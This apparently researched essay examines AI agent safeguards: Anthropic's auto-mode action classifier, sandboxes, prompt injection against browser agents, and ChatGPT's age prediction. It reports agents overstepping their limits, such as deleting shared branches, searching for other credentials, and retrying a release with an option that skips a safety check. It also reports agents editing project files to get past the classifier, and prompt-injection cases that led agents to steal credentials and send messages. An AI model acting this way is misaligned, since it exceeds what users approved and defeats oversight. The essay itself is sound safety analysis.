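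Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising an agent this way can be sensible, but users can only stop a mistake that they notice in time.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of harmful things its agents have done or tried to do. It calls many of them *overeager*, meaning that the agent was pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user would have approved. Anthropic gives these examples:

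- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a codebase. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.
- A user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.
- An agent that ran into a login error searched configuration files for other credentials.
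- After a safety check stopped a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

In other cases an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. Most of these actions would be routine if the user had asked for them, so a reviewer has to know what the user agreed to as well as what the command does.

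### How the classifier replaces the prompt

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files anywhere, and edit files inside the project directory, without a check. The edits are exempt because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which at launch was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with special instructions.

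Like Anthropic's newer jailbreak classifiers, this one works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again and reasons in writing before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

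The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve something. It removed the results mainly because they can contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more overeager actions when it saw the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

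This design withholds information the classifier needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

### What the second stage gives up

Anthropic published results from three sets of actions in March.

| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongful blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
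| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to 40. But it examines only what the first stage has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed, and each dangerous action it releases is an additional miss. On the synthetic leaks, misses rose from 18 to 57.

The 17% comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. These cases may also be easier to catch than those in real use. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

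Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic hasn't published. If they make up one action in 1,000, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. In that case, it is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 800 wrongful blocks. Anthropic says a wrongful block usually requires a single retry. If a retry takes half a minute, 800 of them take nearly seven hours, and losing a live database could easily be worse than that.

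The stronger argument for the second stage is that Claude Code starts asking for permission again after 20 blocks in a session. Without the second stage, the wrongful-block rate is 8.5%, and a session would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average. Long sessions would regularly return to the prompts that users had stopped reading. With the second stage, the rate is 0.4%, and reaching the limit would take about 5,000 actions.

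In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version it tried was a net improvement.

Counting blocks doesn't show how well the classifier works either. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

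### Testers against the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through an unnamed research vendor. The testers used Claude Code on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's decision.

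The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, so the remaining figures in the comparison can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own code as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943, because testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

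Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers missed about five in six. They may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs and nothing real could break. Anthropic describes them as professional testers, but they are labelled developers in a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic doesn't show how closely the testers' experience matched that of Claude Code's users.

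The planted commands may also have favoured the classifier. Anthropic hasn't published them or said how many distinct commands the study used, but it calls them clearly dangerous, so a reader could recognise the danger from the text alone. Real overeager actions look like reasonable steps in the task, and the classifier's usual mistake is to treat them as approved by the user. A command unrelated to the user's request probably doesn't test that weakness. It also gives people no chance to use what they know about their own work, such as which branches belong to a colleague.

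Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in the experiment, so the 89% could partly reflect over-blocking. The classifier's low rate of blocking harmless commands in March makes this unlikely, but the August announcement gives no newer figure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where serious harm is more likely in either mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems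 flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, this gap could appear even if both modes had the same overall rate of harm.

The safety company Apollo Research tried to get harmful actions past the classifier by inserting them into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In the part of the test that used attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic doesn't say whether wrongful blocks increased.

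### A stress test with 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report very different results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how vague each request was, how many items it covered and whether it involved a low-risk or high-risk system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated test environments.

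Each request had a fixed list of things the agent was allowed to change. When a user asked to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, for example, the agent could cancel job-dev-4812-a but had to leave job-dev-4812-s alone. Another model compared each action with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
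| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The classifier blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones. It was therefore no better than chance at telling them apart, and changing the threshold would not have made it useful on these cases.

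Much of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from how Ji and colleagues chose their cases. They deliberately gave permitted and forbidden items similar names, and the information needed to tell them apart was usually in the test system's results, which the classifier never sees. Anthropic's 52 cases had all attracted someone's attention, so they probably included fewer actions that differed from a permitted one by a single letter.

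Unchecked file edits also raised the miss rate. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file where the test environment listed its jobs or stored objects. That file was inside the project directory, so the edit skipped the classifier. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without those tasks the overall miss rate would have been 64%. Most live systems don't keep their state in a project file, but some do, especially where teams manage servers or data pipelines through configuration files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that permitted edits in the working directory still skipped the classifier in a later version of Claude Code.

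The two tests also define a miss differently. Ji and colleagues counted any change to a forbidden item as unsafe, however little harm it would do, while someone had judged Anthropic's cases worth refusing or reporting. The counts also include repeated attempts, and the agent often retried blocked restarts one at a time, which inflated the number of wrongful blocks.

The classifier's overall miss rate depends on what share of the agent's dangerous actions are ambiguous. Suppose it misses 11% of obviously dangerous actions, as in the experiment with testers, and 81% of ambiguous ones. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, it misses 18% overall, and if half are, it misses 46%. Nobody has published that share for ordinary use. Ji and colleagues tested the classifier in April, before Anthropic's improvements, and warn against applying their rate to production traffic.

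In the stress test, the model completed 42 of 128 tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 38 without permission checks. Safe completions rose by five on tasks involving service restarts, although the classifier blocked only one unsafe restart. The researchers ran each request only once in each mode, so chance may explain most of the improvement.

### Sandboxes and their upkeep

Some critics would rather limit what an agent can reach than judge each action. In a *sandbox*, the operating system enforces fixed limits on which files an agent can change and which servers it can contact. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) said he trusted such limits far more than a check by another AI model, which may give different answers to the same question. He also noticed that auto mode's default rules let the agent install any software package a project already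 lists. An attacker who had compromised one of those packages could get malicious code onto the machine this way.

An exercise at Anthropic illustrates his concern. In February 2026 a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks whether the user wanted the action is unlikely to block it, because the user supplied the instruction. A sandbox that blocks the outside server or hides the credentials would stop the theft in every run. Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending private data outside, even at the user's request, but this works only if the classifier recognises the leak.

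Sandboxes can also reduce permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing Claude Code cut these prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely within the sandbox's limits.

The main argument against relying on sandboxes is that they take work to maintain. Anthropic calls them "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and because work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Users who tire of this may switch the sandbox off, as many did with the prompts.

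Fixed rules also can't express much of what users want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that people write for Claude Code in plain language. It estimates that the product's built-in controls could enforce about 16.6% of them, and its own check by human annotators suggests that the true share is lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which a limit on locations or commands can't capture. Similarly, an agent with permission to update a shared codebase can use that permission to damage it without leaving the sandbox.

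Fixed limits can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved servers, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through an approved server. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carried the session's own credentials. A mistake in a fixed rule lets the same attack through every time until someone corrects the rule, which then blocks that attack every time.

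The two kinds of safeguard reduce different parts of the expected harm, which is

dangerous actions attempted × miss rate × harm per miss.

A sandbox limits the harm from dangerous actions that the classifier misses, and can prevent any harm to systems it keeps completely out of the agent's reach. An operator who can't tolerate even one deleted production database should therefore keep the database's credentials away from the agent, whether the classifier misses 7% of dangerous actions or 17%. Anthropic similarly describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments when auto mode launched. The August announcement doesn't repeat that advice, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

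### Which comparison to use

Anthropic wrote in March that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is much safer than running without checks, but it may be worse than careful review of every action. Comparing it with perfect safety doesn't help a user choose, because none of these options is perfectly safe.

The most relevant comparison for a default setting is with what users actually do. Many had already turned off the prompts, and the testers who saw them caught few dangerous commands. Even if people are much more careful with their own code than the experiment suggested, the classifier would probably still do better on clearly dangerous commands. Willison still prefers sandboxes but accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. It is still unclear whether the classifier does better than people on ambiguous actions, because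 Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on their cases.

A safer check can also encourage people to use agents more. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If auto mode led agents to attempt eight times as many dangerous actions, as many would get through as before. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but this doesn't mean it does nine times as much work. Anthropic found that business customers using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which suggests that the use of agents has grown much too little to cancel the benefit.

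Anthropic designed the prompts that users stopped reading, which weakens the comparison with habitual approval. If a classifier is better than those prompts, that justifies replacing them, but it doesn't show that people are useless as reviewers. A system that asked only about a few high-stakes actions might get more attention for each. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built something similar, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. However, the testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that asking less often wouldn't be enough.

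Auto mode should still be compared with attentive review when someone actually provides it. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. For him, the classifier would replace careful judgement, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Users have to recognise such situations themselves, which is harder if they never chose auto mode.

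In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, although the published safety data came from Claude Code. Many users of those apps aren't programmers and are probably worse than the testers at judging a command, so less is lost by replacing their approval. But they may also find it harder to tell when the agent's work needs a closer look.

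## Prompt injection in browsing agents

Auto mode's classifier mainly guards against an agent that misjudges what its user wants. An agent that reads web pages and email is also exposed to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's tests of Atlas, its browser with a built-in AI agent, launched in October 2025. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent opened a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

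### Why the weakness may be permanent

A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process prevents it from treating text on the web page as instructions.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a website field, such as a search box, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by telling the database in advance which part of a query is the command, so that it never executes the rest. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. If a recruiter asks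 a model to assess a CV that contains a hidden line telling it to approve the applicant, the model may do so.

Developers can label outside content as data, scan it for suspicious text, or train models to prioritize the user's instructions. David C argues that these defenses all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one, so they make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using those privileges for them.

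Perfect labels wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. OpenAI advises against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. An agent given that request has to decide which of the demands in a stranger's email its user would endorse. Auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes on similar questions about what the user had consented to.

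David C concluded that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both statements are expert judgements about current technology, not proofs. Even if prompt injection is never fully fixed, attacks could still succeed very rarely.

### What the measured rates cover

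Anthropic began testing its browser agent as a Chrome extension in August 2025 and has since then published success rates for attacks on the agent.

| Test | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards | Could the attacker adapt and retry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% | Not stated |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | Yes, with 100 attempts per environment |
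| Mid-2026, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | Ten attempts per scenario; extent of adaptation unclear |
| Mid-2026, Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% | Ten attempts per scenario; extent of adaptation unclear |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports the pilot's results on 123 test cases. In November, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. Most of that month's improvement came from new safeguards around the model. With the old safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.5 would still have succeeded 7.6% of the time.

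In the table, Opus 4.8 did about four times worse without safeguards than the older Opus 4.5, probably because the test had become harder. For the 2026 test, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers and chose 129 environments in which the agent was certain to see them. In browsing, auto mode combines its check on the agent's actions with probes that scan incoming content for injections, so an attack has to get past both. These safeguards reduced the successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from about 400 in 1,290 to one, and no attempt on Opus 5 succeeded.

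The evidence doesn't support as much confidence in the 0% result as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* expressed. Under the rule of three, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Anthropic classifies the test as adaptive, but its system card describes a curated set of attacks and doesn't explain how far the attackers revised them against Opus 5 with auto mode running. The company was still setting up a live bug bounty, in which outsiders would attack the model directly.

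The 0% result also applies only to auto mode. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but the system card gives no browser result for the probes alone. The system card does not report how often auto mode stopped legitimate browsing in the test.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections hidden in content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. OpenAI used an automated attacker to generate the direct attacks. The average for hidden injections doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed after repeated attempts.

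*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score for the newer GPT-6 Sol that implies a failure rate of 2.87%. Cross took the score from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card and doesn't report whether the attacker could adapt or retry. This is weak evidence of an improvement on 3.77%, since the two tests may differ. OpenAI describes another model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

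Results also depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. Anthropic tested several companies' models on 1,130 fixed attacks that had worked well across different models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the related GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's own test, attackers succeeded against Luna 2.94% of the time, slightly less often than against Sol.

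A measured rate also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a new kind of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The same kind of attack works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How repetition changes the rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

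1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each prompt injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic acknowledged in November that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". OpenAI has called some of its browsing and developer-tool tests "saturated" because its latest model scored above 97%, but a 3% failure rate would give an attacker a 95% chance over the same number of attempts.

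Real attempts aren't independent, and measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The others come from Anthropic's test with 1,130 fixed attacks.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured after repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
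|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The gap arises because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and almost never in others. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on controlling a desktop without added safeguards, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Only 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. An attacker might therefore fail a thousand times on one task but succeed within about a dozen attempts on another.

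Attackers can also get many attempts from a single injection, because many agents may read the same page. If 10,000 agents read an injection that works 1% of the time, it will succeed against 100 of them on average, even if the outcomes are correlated. An attack can spread further if a compromised agent passes it on. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity in August 2026. A web page made Atlas's agent message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts, inviting them to sign up for the newsletter that had led the agent to the page.

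Attackers outside a laboratory usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and repeated failures make them easier to detect. Willison describes an experiment in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an email agent running on Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret. None succeeded, and Google suspended the agent's account because it received so many emails. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one set-up, in which the agent had explicit rules against following instructions in emails.

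### Limiting what a success can do

Even if developers can't reduce the success rate of attacks to zero, they can limit the damage each successful attack does, as sandboxes do for coding agents. David C recommends doing this with fixed rules in ordinary software. He cites the principle that an agent reading text from someone should have only the privileges its user would give that person. An agent that had read a stranger's email, for example, couldn't forward or delete anything. This would prevent a great deal of damage, but it would also remove much of the reason for letting an agent manage an inbox.

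Most products use looser limits. Atlas and Claude's browser extension ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases. Confirmation works well when the action is obviously wrong. A user who wanted an out-of-office reply would notice a resignation letter, but might overlook one incorrect address in an otherwise normal email. Requests also interrupt the user, and frequent ones encourage the habitual approval that Anthropic found in Claude Code.

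A confirmation also protects only the actions it covers. In another of Zenity's experiments, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas's agent from completing a purchase on Amazon, but the researchers then got the agent to place the order by a different route.

Atlas can also run its agent in logged-out mode, without access to the user's accounts. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't read the user's mail or spend money through a saved account, however reliable the attack is. The attacker could still make the agent give false information, such as a misleading product comparison. In this mode, the agent can look for flights but can't check them against the user's calendar. OpenAI suggests that users who need logins limit them to the sites the task requires.

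Claude's extension lets users grant or revoke access to individual sites, and during the pilot Anthropic blocked financial services entirely, so users couldn't ask it to check a bank statement. Narrow permissions matter most when an agent visits private and untrusted sites in the same session. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data (the same-origin policy), but an agent with access to both sites can carry data between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests of seven AI browsers by University of Washington researchers. In four of the browsers, an injection on one page could give an attacker access to data from another site. Keeping private accounts and the open web in separate sessions would reduce this risk, but an agent then couldn't compare hotel websites with travel dates in the user's email.

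Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas also has a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Supervision gives users a chance to stop an attack, but it takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Developers can meanwhile look for new attacks before criminals find them. OpenAI trained a model to write injections and test them in a simulator. The simulator returns the target agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. When it finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and strengthens the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI updated Atlas this way in December 2025.

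Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder. Months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

This method takes little effort from users, but a model trained to distrust instructions on web pages may also ignore directions that its user wants it to follow. OpenAI's post about Atlas doesn't report how often this happens. Like monitoring, fast patches come too late for the first victims of an attack that the developer didn't anticipate.

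### Whether the benefits justified release

OpenAI and Anthropic compare prompt injection with the scams and phishing emails that people already face. The comparison supports the modest claim that a product can be worth using even if criminals sometimes succeed, since people continue to use email despite fraud.

The comparison doesn't show whether an agent makes its user safer. That depends on how often the user would have fallen for the same messages, which the companies' posts don't report. Some injections, such as white text on a white background, add a new risk because a person would never see them. A weakness in a model also exposes everyone who uses it, unlike one person's gullibility.

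Anthropic released its extension in stages, which limited the number of people exposed to the weaker early version. It started with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, when attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time in tests with safeguards. After the new safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4% on a different test, it expanded access to everyone on its Max plan. But Anthropic didn't state in either announcement what rate the product had to reach before the next stage. It also argued that browser agents were inevitable and that other companies were already releasing them, an argument with the same weakness as measuring marginal risk against competitors' models.

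Many security specialists are more critical. Experts told Nolan (2025) that the risks were "a feature not a bug" (*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Darinor argues that the Washington study should end the debate about whether browser agents are ready. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said that users risked account takeovers and data leaks, and that companies should be more careful about how much access they give agents. Zenity found more than 20 security problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and considered Atlas the best protected product it tested. The company has a commercial interest in these warnings, and its demonstrations show what attackers can do but not how often they do it.

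How often agents encounter injections could decide the dispute. Suppose an agent saves its user ten minutes per session, encounters an injection in one session in 1,000, and follows 1% of the injections it encounters. One session in 100,000 is then compromised, and users save about 16,700 hours for each compromise. That could easily be worthwhile. If attackers placed injections in one session in ten, users would save only about 167 hours per compromise, and an emptied bank account could outweigh that. A low attack rate today wouldn't justify much confidence about the future, because wider use of agents gives criminals more reason to target them.

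Whether a failure rate is tolerable also depends on what the agent can access. An agent that compares products without logging in can do little damage, so even an attack success rate of several percent may be tolerable. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can make payments unattended needs much stronger protection. Willison still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, even though he thinks attacks have become much harder. David C similarly writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Their advice is easier to defend than a general verdict on browser agents because it doesn't depend on whether the true attack success rate is 3% or 0.1%.

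### Whether users can understand the risk

Developers leave part of this decision to users. Anthropic tells users that its Chrome extension "still carries inherent risks" and that understanding these risks will help them use it safely. During the pilot, Anthropic recommended avoiding sites with financial, legal or medical information. OpenAI asks users to limit logins, give specific instructions and check confirmation requests carefully. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* lists seven precautions for readers.

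Most people can understand what a stranger could do with their email account. They are much less able to judge how likely that is, because they may not be able to see an injection on the page and the published success rates don't measure the risk per user. Suppose each injection an agent encounters has an independent 1.4% chance of succeeding. A user whose agent encounters one a month has about a 16% chance of a successful attack within a year, and at one a day a successful attack is almost certain. Real injections may be weaker than those in Anthropic's test, but users can't tell whether they are.

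A warning that lists which accounts an agent can read and what the agent can do without asking would be more useful than the percentage of attacks that succeed. It would let users decide whether the agent's help is worth the access. Users still couldn't lower that percentage or see attacks on other users, so the developer would remain responsible for doing both.

Users also can't accept the risk on behalf of everyone it affects. An inbox contains other people's letters, medical news and addresses. Zenity's demonstration sent messages to every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. These people didn't choose to use the agent and may not know it has access to their messages.

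## ChatGPT's age prediction and its two kinds of error

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of people who use ChatGPT on its consumer plans, so it could give those under 18 a more restricted version. It mistakes some adults for minors, and they lose features until they prove their age. It also mistakes some teenagers for adults and leaves them with the adult version, an error it may never discover.

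### How the system works

Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the restricted version automatically, so the estimate matters mainly for everyone else. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI says it defaults to the restricted version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

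The restrictions reduce exposure to gore, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. In August OpenAI built them into a version called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version also includes break reminders and prompts that steer students away from copying homework answers.

An adult who ends up in the teen version can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government identity document, or both. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops estimating their age. Until a user is verified, the estimate can change, so someone who has used the adult version for years may lose access to it.

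### Why only one error corrects itself

A wrongful block occurs when OpenAI classifies an adult as a teenager, and a miss occurs when it classifies a teenager as an adult. When a new estimate moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI emails them and prompts them to verify their age. The adult knows about the error, wants to fix it and usually has a way to.

A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult gets no such notice. Many would prefer the adult version anyway and would lose it by completing the age check. The error therefore lasts until the estimate changes, a parent intervenes or the teenager turns 18.

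This difference also distorts what OpenAI can learn from complaints. Each adult who verifies their age confirms a wrongful block, but a missed teenager looks the same in OpenAI's records as a correctly classified adult. If OpenAI relied on complaints and verifications alone, it would keep loosening the system, and its measured errors would fall even as it missed more teenagers. To count the teenagers it misses, OpenAI has to look for them, for example by testing the system on people whose ages it has confirmed another way.

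Under the threshold rule, an error that lasts a week should count for less than one that lasts a year. Suppose a day without protection does a teenager ten times as much harm as a day of needless restriction does an adult. If both errors lasted a year, OpenAI should restrict any account with more than a 9% chance of belonging to a minor. If every misjudged adult verified their age within a week, but errors about teenagers still lasted a year, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%.

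However, some adults will refuse to verify. If one in five refuses and stays restricted all year, the average wrongful block lasts about 79 days instead of 7, and the threshold rises to about 2%. The people who refuse account for nearly all of the lost days. The calculation leaves out any harm from the identity check itself.

A threshold of 2% would still be strict. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release* (2026), and about 100 million users are under 18, according to press reports. A randomly chosen user would therefore have about a 12.5% chance of being a minor, which is well above the threshold. On these assumptions, OpenAI should give new users the teen version until it has good evidence that they are adults. At first, it has to rely mainly on the age they typed in, which a teenager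 can make up.

### What adults object to

Adults began complaining about wrongful restrictions while OpenAI was still testing the system. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about topics relevant to teenagers may all trigger the error. If so, a teacher or a night-shift worker may be wrongly restricted much more often than the average adult.

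Many of the complaints were about privacy. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Others worried that OpenAI would train models on their images or that optional checks would lead to compulsory ones.

OpenAI replies that it never receives the selfie or document and that Persona deletes them within seven days. Users can also keep using the teen version without verifying. These safeguards limit what a leak could expose, but users who verify must still trust another company with their face or passport. TechRadar reported that Persona gave OpenAI only a yes or no, but OpenAI now says on its help page that it receives a date of birth or an age prediction. The page also says that some users get notices requiring them to verify, sometimes by a deadline, which gives some support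 to the worry about compulsory checks.

Adults who dislike having OpenAI infer their age from their conversations can write to the company to object. The help page's other way to stop the predictions is to verify their age through Persona, which also requires them to disclose personal information.

In January OpenAI promised that misjudged adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. According to its help page, whether adults can verify their age now varies by account, although they can do so at any time if a new estimate has moved them out of the adult version. An adult who can't verify could stay wrongly restricted for as long as a minor mistaken for an adult keeps full access.

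### A 12% miss rate

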